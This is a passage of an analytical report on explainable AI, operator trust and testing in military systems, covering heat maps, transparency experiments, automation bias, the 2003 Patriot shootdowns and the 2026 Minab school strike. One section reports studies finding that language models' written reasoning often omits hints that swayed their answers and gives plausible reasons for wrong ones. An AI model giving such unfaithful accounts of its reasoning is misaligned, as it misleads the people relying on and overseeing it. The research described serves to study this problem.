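Route A takes 60 minutes with a risk of 2, so it scores 80. Route B takes 45 minutes with a risk of 4, so it scores 85. The tool picks A, which has the lower score. An officer can check the sum and see everything that went into it. If the enemy brings a new drone that hunts vehicles on open roads, the old risk figures may be wrong, and the tool will present its sum the same way as before. But the list of factors is short, so the officer has a fair chance of noticing that the new drone isn't on it.

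Brookings states that more complex models tend to be more accurate but harder to explain. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that this trade-off does not exist for many kinds of data. When each column in a dataset has a clear meaning, such as a person's age, simple models often do as well as complicated ones. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use.

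Images are harder because a single pixel means very little. In 2019 Rudin and colleagues built a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of an image with parts of its training images. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks. But Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that such a network can match parts that a person would not find similar, so it may be harder to understand than it seems.

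Whether there is a trade-off therefore depends on the data. Developers of supply-planning or maintenance-forecasting systems may lose nothing by using a readable model, and they should have to show otherwise before choosing an opaque one. Nobody has shown that a fully readable model can compete with opaque ones on drone video or radar.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of a picture that most affected the output. One way to make it is to cover the picture bit by bit:

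- Run the picture through the classifier and record the probability of "tank".
- Cover one patch with grey and run it again.
- importance of the patch = first probability − second probability
- Repeat for every patch, and colour each one by its importance.

If covering the turret lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, the turret's importance is 0.60. If covering some sand lowers it from 0.90 to 0.85, the sand's importance is 0.05. Other methods calculate how strongly each pixel affects the logit, which is much faster than covering parts of the image.

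A heat map can be very useful to a tester. Shaya found that networks could often identify a vehicle in a radar image from the ground around it, and a heat map that highlighted the ground would be a sign that a network was doing this.

The pilot gets much less from a heat map. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) retells an example from Rudin in which software produced two heat maps for one picture of a dog. One showed the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they looked almost the same. A heat map shows where the evidence is but not why it counts as evidence. If a classifier mistook a bicycle for a truck, the map would probably highlight the wheels, which would look reasonable.

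The methods also have technical problems. Covering the turret with a grey square makes the picture unlike the training pictures, so the probability may change because of the square rather than the missing turret. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the numbers inside trained networks with random ones and drew the maps again. Some popular methods gave nearly the same map as before, so those maps can't have depended much on what the network had learned.

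### Similar examples and counterfactuals

Software can also show the operator the training pictures that most resemble the new one. It compares features, as the nearest-neighbour detector does, and displays the closest few pictures with their labels. If they all show tanks on sand and the camera is pointing at a bus in snow, the operator can quickly see the mismatch. This is probably the most helpful of the picture methods for an unfamiliar input. But the search always returns the closest pictures, even when none is similar, so the display should include the distance. The method also fails when the network's features miss the difference that matters, as when a network trained on cats could not tell dogs from cats. And if a drone carries its training pictures, the enemy may recover them after a crash.

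A counterfactual is a statement of what would have changed the output. To find one, software searches for the smallest change to the input that produces a different answer:

- choose x′ as close as possible to x, such that f(x′) is the other answer

In the route example, the tool would have picked B if B's risk had been below 3.5, because 45 + 10 × 3.5 = 80. An officer who knows that engineers cleared the mines from route B this morning can act on this explanation immediately.

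For images, the smallest change that switches the label from "tank" to "truck" is often noise too faint to see, which makes the altered image an adversarial example. Developers can restrict the search to realistic images, but this requires an image generator, whose training data also have gaps. If the input is a bicycle, the counterfactual would show how to make it more like a tank, but would not indicate that both labels are wrong.

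### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences and answer follow-up questions, which suits a staff officer far better than a heat map. But it generates the reasons in the same way as any other text, so they need not describe what produced the answer. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it does. They usually test this with hints:

- Ask a question and record the answer.
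- Ask it again with a hint towards a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
- Keep the cases in which the answer switches to C, since the hint very probably caused the switch.
- Count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tried a similar idea on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always "A". Biases of this kind reduced accuracy by as much as 36% on 13 tasks. The models' explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern, and often gave plausible reasons for the wrong answer.

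Chen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both did so less often on harder questions, so stated reasons may be less reliable when a question is unfamiliar.

An officer might give a language model a set of terrain reports and an email in which the commander favours the northern route. If the model recommends that route and cites slopes and bridges, the officer can't tell from the explanation whether the terrain or the email led to the recommendation. Deleting the email and asking again might show which, but the officer would need to ask several times because the model's answers can vary even when the input is the same.

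These percentages are for models that newer ones have replaced, and a model can use a hint without writing anything down. When an answer depends on a long calculation, the model probably relies more on its written steps, which would make them more informative to a reader. A stated reason can also be useful even if it isn't what led the model to its answer. If the model cites a 40-tonne limit from a bridge survey, the officer can look up the survey.

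### Showing the plan, the reasoning and the forecast

For operators with little time, much of the research concerns what belongs on the display. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for Australia's defence research organisation, describes the most common scheme, which Jessie Chen and colleagues published in 2014. It is called the Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency model and has three levels:

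- **Level 1, current action:** the system's state, goal and proposed action. "Send the boat to search the harbour."
- **Level 2, reasoning:** the constraints and trade-offs behind the proposal. "The boat is slower than the drone, but the drone's camera can't see through fog."
- **Level 3, projection:** the expected result and how uncertain it is. "Arrival in 20 minutes. The effect of fog on speed is uncertain."

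The levels follow an older theory that people stay aware of a situation by perceiving what is there, understanding it and predicting what comes next. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time might not need all three levels, only the proposed action and the projected outcome.

For unfamiliar inputs, the projection is the most valuable and least dependable part. The display can warn about fog only if the software can represent fog. If nobody thought of fog, the display will show an arrival time with no warning.

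### Experiments on supervising uncrewed vehicles

Researchers have tested these levels mostly with simulated missions in which software recommends a plan and a person accepts or rejects it. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of detail. The software was wrong on three of every eight missions because it did not take into account outside information that the participants had, such as the commander's intent. Adding the software's reasoning raised correct acceptances by 11% and correct rejections by 12%. Adding a statement of what the software was unsure about raised them by a further 2% and 14%, so it mainly helped people reject bad plans.

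Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, also found that people in a base-defence task made better decisions when given more detail, but took longer. In a larger Australian experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing between two vehicles after seeing advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, then pooled the results of a series of such experiments.

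| Study | Accuracy with more detail | Decision time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | higher | no increase | no increase |
| Stowers and colleagues | higher | longer | no significant increase |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | higher | about 1 second shorter | slightly lower |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, pooled | higher | shorter | lower |

The 2024 figures show where the improvement came from. With the fuller display, students accepted 91% of the correct advice, up from about 86%. They rejected 73% of the wrong advice, compared with 72% before, which is no real change. Over all missions:

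- basic display: 0.75 × 86% + 0.25 × 72% = 82.5% correct choices
- fuller display: 0.75 × 91% + 0.25 × 73% = 86.5% correct choices

The students had chosen correctly 82–84% of the time in the practice missions without any advice, so the basic advice made them quicker but hardly more accurate.

Students could see the errors in the fuller display. When the software overlooked a factor such as rain, the display left out the symbol for rain, and when it miscalculated, the wrong number appeared above the bar. Students still accepted 27% of the wrong advice. A display that exposes a missing factor, as a screen listing the inputs to an air-strike plan would, can help the operator catch the error, but many people will still miss it. An earlier experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2023) suggests why. Extra detail helped people reject wrong advice when they knew that the software was unreliable, but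 they still tended to accept errors from software they knew to be reliable.

### What confidence labels added

About half the students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned that these meant 90% and 60%. The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, time or workload, though students accepted less advice and took longer when confidence was lower. They rejected only 64% of wrong advice labelled "highly" confident, against 74% of wrong advice labelled "somewhat" confident. On the highly confident missions they chose correctly about 88% of the time, slightly less often than if they had accepted all the advice.

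In a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, confidence displays did help pilots deal with ice on a simulated aircraft. When confidence was low, the advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it. In both experiments, the confidence labels matched the software's real accuracy. That match can fail on unfamiliar inputs, as it did in the 2021 Air Force test, and the labels would then lead people to accept the software's errors.

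### When more detail doesn't help

Tatasciore and colleagues also let people choose the amount of detail for each mission, because they expected people to read details more carefully if they had asked for them. In the first experiment, 73 students completed 150 missions with advice that was wrong 20% of the time. Across two experiments, participants asked for the fuller display on 41% of missions, mostly those that seemed difficult, but their accuracy didn't improve. It also didn't improve when they always got the fuller display. However, the pooled analysis, which covers far more data, still supports showing more detail.

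Extra information can also do harm. Bhaskara describes a task in which people guided a convoy with software that suggested route changes. Telling them the reason for a change, such as dense fog, helped, but telling them how old the fog report was made their performance worse, apparently because it confused them.

Most of these participants were students working quietly on a single task. Tatasciore and colleagues note that fuller displays have not made up for the effects of time pressure or a second task, and a pilot would have both. But experts in more realistic simulations of nuclear plants and ship navigation have generally benefited from fuller displays too. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* includes evidence that operators responded faster to system upsets when their displays showed more about what the automation was doing.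 The benefit is probably real, but it is modest and larger for routine good advice than for rare bad advice.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA's programme, launched in 2016, funded teams to build models and explanations that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI, as *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) recounts. By its end, the teams had run user studies with about 12,700 people, including some 1,900 under supervision. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help. Reading the explanations could also take so much effort that performance fell. The programme also reported that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.

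That last finding is the most encouraging for unexpected inputs, but the 2024 experiment suggests the opposite. The tasks may explain the difference. In the 2024 experiment, people had at most 25 seconds and had to check a graph against a map to find an error. One DARPA team gave people a structured routine for reviewing an AI's decisions afterwards, modelled on the Army's after-action reviews. Those who followed it found more of the flaws in the AI's reasoning and raised fewer false alarms than those who had only the explanations. The routine is much better suited to testing or debriefing than to use in a cockpit.

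*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes another team's main study, in which people played a version of the strategy game StarCraft II. They played alone, then with an AI helper, then with the helper after seeing explanations of its actions. They could choose when to use the helper, so they had a strong reason to learn its weaknesses. This tests explanations better than asking people whether they liked them, although practice could account for part of any improvement in the last round. The team found it difficult to explain very technical systems to people who weren't developers.

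Few researchers have run even this kind of test. In 2025 a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126, or 0.7%, included tests of their methods with people. The team had expected 30 to 40%. A keyword search will miss some user studies, but the share would still be low unless it missed nearly all of them.

### Are explanations mainly for engineers?

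Wood, a philosopher, argues in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* that explanations are valuable mainly to the people who design military AI and those who investigate its failures. When a weapon is unsupervised, nobody is there to read an explanation during the attack. An explanation given beforehand would be too long to use, because it would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light the weapon might encounter. When a weapon is supervised, a short explanation leaves out subtle factors, and a full one takes longer to read than combat allows.

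Wood also fears that explanations could make things worse. Commanders might assume that anyone with general training can run any explainable system, or treat explainability as a box to tick before deployment. Wood thinks operators need to know the machine well enough to predict it, as a handler knows a dog. Wood's dog, Buddy, has at least six kinds of sniffing, and Wood knows which one means Buddy has found food. A stranger who had read a full description of all six still couldn't tell them apart.

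The argument about time is strong for the pilot in the bus example, and the heat-map evidence supports it. But the argument conflates two things that the National Academies distinguish. The students in the 2024 experiment lacked long experience with the software, yet seeing its reasoning still made them faster and more accurate. Brookings adds that operators who don't understand a decision may hesitate to act on it, which would waste the speed the machine was supposed to provide.

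Wood cites the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood blames poor teamwork and a poor interface, and says that explanations of the ship's software would not have helped. This is fair, but the incident also supports the case for better displays. The ship's data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending, and a screen that made the climb obvious might have prevented the attack.

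A handler learns how a machine behaves by using it, so even if no software update makes that knowledge out of date, it is least reliable for an object that is new to both the handler and the machine. The handler's only clue may then be a missing symbol on the display or a row of training pictures that look nothing like the target.

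## When operators trust the machine too much or too little

An operator who spots such a clue still has to decide whether to overrule the machine. An operator with calibrated trust would rely on it less where it is less reliable, but people err in both directions. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Unwarranted rejection, usually called algorithm aversion, is discarding a correct output the operator had good reason to accept.

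Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An operator who attacks a bus because the screen labels it a tank makes an error of commission. An operator who misses something because the machine raised no alarm and they didn't look makes an error of omission. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored simulated cockpit gauges, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it missed, while students without it responded to 97%.

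*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes as an example of unwarranted rejection, because the ship's combat system was right about the airliner and the crew acted against it. The example does not quite fit, because the crew misreported what their display showed and may never have decided to overrule it.

### Behaviour and questionnaires

To measure trust by behaviour, researchers usually have a person answer first, then show the machine's advice and offer a chance to change the answer. The share of people who switch is easy to count, but it doesn't show whether they were right to. For that, researchers also need to know whether the advice was correct:

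| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | correct use | unwarranted rejection |
| Advice is wrong | automation bias | correct rejection |

Questionnaires measure how much people agree with statements about a machine. One that Jian and colleagues published in 2000 has 12 statements, for example that the system is dependable or that it is deceptive, each rated on a seven-point scale. It is popular because it takes only a few minutes and needs no special equipment.

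Trust questionnaires and observed behaviour can give different results. Kahn and colleagues gave the same trust questionnaire to US Army cadets and members of the public. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. A questionnaire about AI in general is therefore weak evidence of how an operator will use a particular machine.

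### When review makes the results worse

Suppose a person reviews every output of a classifier. Three numbers determine how often the two of them together are right:

- a = the machine's accuracy
- f = the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrules
- d = the share of errors that the reviewer corrects
- team accuracy = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × d

Take a reviewer who overrules 5% of the correct outputs and corrects 30% of the errors:

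| Machine alone | Calculation | Machine with reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.30 | about 92% |
| 86% | 0.86 × 0.95 + 0.14 × 0.30 | about 86% |
| 60% | 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30 | 69% |

The same operator, working equally well, can improve on the accuracy of a poor machine and reduce that of a good one. The break-even machine accuracy is d / (d + f), where d is the share of the machine's errors that the operator corrects and f is the share of its correct outputs that the operator wrongly changes. Here it is about 86%. Above that level, the operator introduces more errors than they correct, because most of the machine's outputs are already right.

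In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but slightly worse than the better of the two partners alone. Pairs tended to outperform the better partner when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options, which is what most military reviewers do. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, when AI was weaker than it is today. A stronger AI would be the better partner on more tasks, so pairs would do worse than the AI alone on more of them.

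Based on the formula, review is probably best saved for unfamiliar inputs, where the machine is least accurate. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of familiar images and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and that one image in ten is unfamiliar. With no review, accuracy is 91.5%. If the reviewer checks everything, accuracy falls to about 89.5%. If the reviewer checks only the unfamiliar images, it rises to 92.4%, assuming a detector flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones.

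It also assumes that d stays at 30% on unfamiliar images, which is optimistic because the operator may never have seen the object either, and because people learn to stop checking after a long run of correct outputs. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found significantly more errors from automation bias when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If d drops to 5%, review lowers the 60% machine to 59%.

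All these figures weight every mistake equally, which is wrong for targeting. Suppose a system labels 1,000 targets "valid" and is correct about 950 of them. The reviewer blocks 15 of the 50 wrong strikes and about 48 of the right ones. This lowers accuracy, but the review is still worthwhile if hitting a wrong target is more than about three times as bad as passing over a right one. Most people would say that hitting a school full of children is far more than three times as bad as passing over a valid target.

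### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

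In most rounds, after giving a first answer, participants saw advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and they decided at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate rose and then fell with their background in AI:

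| Background in AI | Lowest | Peak | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about it) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, use of AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. People with no background in AI avoid it, those with some rely on it too much, and those with the most know when to check its output.

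The curve is probably real, but the evidence doesn't support "too much", because these rates count every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. Even with no time limit, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice from a system that might be more accurate.

### West Point cadets

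There are very few behavioural experiments on military operators. Paul Lushenko's 2025 experiment measured stated trust by having members of the US military rate hypothetical AI systems with different features. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

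The main comparison covered the easier rounds with AI advice, where everyone could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. These figures include the rounds with correct advice, about half the total, in which nobody could make that mistake. In the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

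That difference is large and remained after the adjustments, but its cause is much less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and training with AI, though they say they can't prove it. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once they took the other factors into account, which counts against training with AI as an explanation. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the public, and the adjustment may not remove the whole effect of being able to recognise the aircraft.

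The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that unwarranted rejection is far more common than automation bias. The 45% figure looks too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. The cadets played 1,180 easy rounds in total, and four of the nine experimental conditions used AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had it. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them. The paper counts advice as followed only if the person switches to it, so a cadet who was already right and kept the same answer would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

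Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters called the adviser thoroughly tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration. The cadets' response was sensible, but the "thoroughly tested" advice was no more accurate than the rest. An officer could make the same mistake by relying on a system in snow because it passed its tests in the desert.

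The experiment also left out errors of omission. Its participants were students taking a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit, and none had spent months using a machine that was nearly always right.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The software used rules written by programmers rather than machine learning, but the crews faced the same decision about whether to believe the software's label.

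On 23 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Its flight path matched the battery software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its IFF equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide. They believed a missile was heading for them and fired.

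The British board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, spread the blame widely:

- The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were too loose for the threat that Iraq posed.
- The crew's training concentrated on recognising generic threats and neglected false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.
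- If the crew had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's path changed.

The crew did check the label, but they relied on the missing IFF reply, which the software had already taken into account. Their check repeated part of the machine's evidence, even though it felt like confirmation.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala after the software reported a ballistic missile. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre writes that the crew had orders to bring the launchers to "ready", a step short of firing. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

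The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for the attack its designers had in mind, in which many missiles would arrive at once. In Iraq there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even a low rate of misclassification was dangerous. Horowitz and Kahn likewise describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because units normally used the automated settings.

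### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of US operations against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that no other country in the conflict is known to use. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

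The data failure is the best-established part. The building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images showed new walls, separate entrances and a play area. The Decoder reports that an analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a software tool that was not linked to the official target database. People reviewed the site several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry.

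Much less is known about the checks before the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers usually recheck each target in the last 24 to 48 hours and can have software compare old and new satellite images if something seems odd. The military experts Albergotti interviewed didn't know whether anyone had requested such a comparison. It is also unclear whether Central Command used an optional procedure for verifying the intelligence behind a target. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, so its framing deserves caution.

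Accounts of AI's role conflict, at least on the surface:

- Albergotti's sources, speaking in March, blamed human analysts. They said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while this compound had probably been on a list for years.
- Bloomberg reported in September that officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation cited heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, along with outdated intelligence, a wrong classification and compressed timelines. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, summarises that report, and EconoTimes adds Bloomberg's claim that the Maven Smart System recommended the site.
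- Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets by itself and that commanders decide on every strike.

All three could be true. People could have left a wrong entry in the database, Maven could have recommended the site because of it, and a commander could have approved the recommendation. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) roughly agrees, arguing that AI did not necessarily create the bad intelligence but carried it into decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it. The first claim is well supported. The second depends on whether anyone skipped a check, either because Maven had recommended the site or because the schedule was too tight, and no public evidence settles that. In mid-October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported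 that the Pentagon would withhold its findings until after 3 November at the earliest.

Minab is therefore better evidence about d than about automation bias, which has not been proven in this case. However carefully a reviewer compares a recommendation with the database it came from, the two will agree. If the error is in the database itself, d is close to zero unless the reviewer has an independent source, such as a recent photograph. An internet search might have been enough, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

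Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", because armed forces must take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians.

### Does approval mean anything at speed?

According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The first day's rate works out to about one target every 86 seconds. If carefully reviewing a target takes ten minutes, reviewing 1,000 takes about 167 hours, which is enough work for about 21 people on eight-hour shifts.

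Critics fear that approval then becomes a formality. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that approval may not be enough to keep people in control. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, warns of "short-circuiting critical human review". Smaller staffs add to the worry because they leave fewer people who might know that a building is a school. Before the war, one Army corps with Maven needed only 20 people for targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite.

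Others argue that AI gives people better information and more time to think. Cooper says it cut processes from hours or days to seconds. Albergotti thinks AI would probably not have made the analysts' mistake at Minab, because software can compare satellite images and search public records for every target on a list. That is plausible, and the military seems to agree. Since the strike, Central Command, the Maven office and the contractor Palantir have made dozens of changes so that Maven flags inconsistencies and helps analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven still can't correct the official database. In the Air Force's DASH experiments, software was also faster than planners and, in one round, right more often.

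The dispute depends mostly on how commanders use the time that software saves. If software cuts an hour's work on a target to five minutes, a staff can spend the other 55 checking that target or move on to eleven more. The Iran figures suggest that a good part of the saved time went into more targets.

Speed can't be the whole explanation, though. Planners list fixed targets long before a war, and the Minab entry was wrong for years when there was no time pressure. A slower campaign with the same database might have hit the same school a week later.

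The organisation's rules matter too. Early press reports on Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested people to target in Gaza, claimed that officers spent only seconds on each name. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and say Lavender's use reflected the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an officer who approved a doubtful name was following policy, and training against automation bias would not have changed the result.

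### Training, delays and displayed uncertainty

Training seems to work best when people see the machine fail. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, participants who had experienced rare failures of a decision aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. Some of those who had experienced failures still followed wrong advice. General lessons about AI are less certain to help. On the Horowitz and Kahn curve, a short course might move a sceptical beginner to the peak, where reliance is highest.

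Practice also has to continue after the course, because months of correct outputs weaken what it taught. Airport security software occasionally inserts a fake image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they catch. A targeting staff could do the same with false entries in a training copy of its target list. This would give an estimate of d, which is otherwise hard to get because a reviewer who approves everything may have an excellent machine or may not be reading the entries.

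Delays help by giving people time to think before they agree with the AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several kinds of delay on people choosing healthier meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, and others had to wait for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But participants disliked the most effective ones, and a busy staff would probably look for ways to avoid them.

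The risk of waiting varies widely between targets. The Patriot crew had a minute, and if the label had been right, a missile would have been getting closer during any delay. The school at Minab had stood on the same spot for years, and taking an extra day to get a new photograph of a building would usually do little harm. A long delay for buildings and a short one, or none, for incoming missiles therefore makes more sense than the same delay for all targets.

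Showing operators how uncertain a system is has had mixed results. Confidence labels made no overall difference to accuracy in the 2024 vehicle-choice experiment. With language models, expressing uncertainty in words may help. Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of an AI system, and those who saw answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" agreed with it less and got more questions right. But the model has to express uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong, and it often fails to do so on unfamiliar inputs.

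Some kinds of uncertainty don't depend on the model. A targeting screen could show the date of the newest image beside each recommendation, and a date of 2019 beside the building in Minab would have been informative. But old data are common. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. If half the entries carry a warning, people will learn to click past it. The software would therefore need to block approval until somebody has looked at a new image, and a commander would need to accept that some targets will drop off the day's list.

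## Testing the machine and the team

An army might add the date of the newest image to its targeting screen and block approval of old entries. To learn whether officers study the new picture or click past it, the army still has to watch them work, with a few wrong entries planted among the right ones. Test and evaluation (T&E) is the formal process of measuring whether a military system works. Developmental tests guide the design while engineers can still change it. Operational tests use realistic conditions and the kind of people who will use the system in service.

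Two Department of Defense guidebooks cover most of this process for AI. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) deals mainly with machine learning. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) deals with machines that act physically on their own. The guidance in both is for government test teams and is not mandatory.

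The February guidebook concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Nobody has a theory that predicts where a neural network's output will change abruptly. An aircraft's behaviour, by contrast, mostly changes smoothly between two tested speeds, and testers know from physics to take care near the speed of sound, where it can change abruptly.

### Held-out data

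Testing starts with data that developers keep out of training. This held-out data usually comes from the same collection as the training data, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how the system will handle unexpected inputs.

Testing on randomly chosen examples is especially undemanding with video. If developers shuffle the frames from 50 drone flights and hold out a fifth at random, nearly every test frame has an almost identical neighbour in the training set, filmed a fraction of a second earlier or later. Holding out ten whole flights makes the test harder, and holding out every flight over snow makes it harder still. Shaya's radar networks, for example, did far worse in new scenes than on held-out images from the training scenes.

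Test data can also be too different from the training data. The Department of Defense warns in the February guidebook that such a test may make the model fail without showing what it can do. Researchers are still working on ways to measure how similar two datasets are. Testers can partly avoid the problem by reporting separate scores for the random frames, the new flights and the new terrain. They need to know what the model trained on to do that, but standard contract wording on "data" may not give the government access to the training set.

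A model can also do well on the wrong measure. The February guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a sensor that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards only detecting attacks, training will penalise misses heavily and false alarms hardly at all. The sensor may then raise so many false alarms that nobody can use it on a mission. Developers can't decide by themselves how to weigh the two errors, because how serious each one is depends on what the unit is doing.

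### Stress tests

Testers then damage the test pictures on purpose, adding blur, noise, darkness or a smear across the lens, and measure how quickly accuracy falls.

Metamorphic testing needs no new labels. The tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the right answer. For example, rotating a picture of a tank by ten degrees should not change its label. This makes the method suitable for unlabelled field footage. But it detects only inconsistency, so a model that labels a bus as a tank at every angle will pass.

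Testers can also let a program search for failures. The program alters a picture, checks the model's output and uses the result to choose the next alteration. The Department of Defense recommends such searches because a model can fail under some conditions well inside its tested range. Suppose a classifier succeeds with no haze, 50% haze and 100% haze. Conventional statistical methods fill in the gaps between tested points, so they would also predict success at 70%, but a search might find that the classifier fails there.

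Testers can prove that a failure exists by searching for one, but they need a random sample of realistic conditions to estimate how often it will happen. The February guidebook therefore calls for separate measurements of average and worst-case performance.

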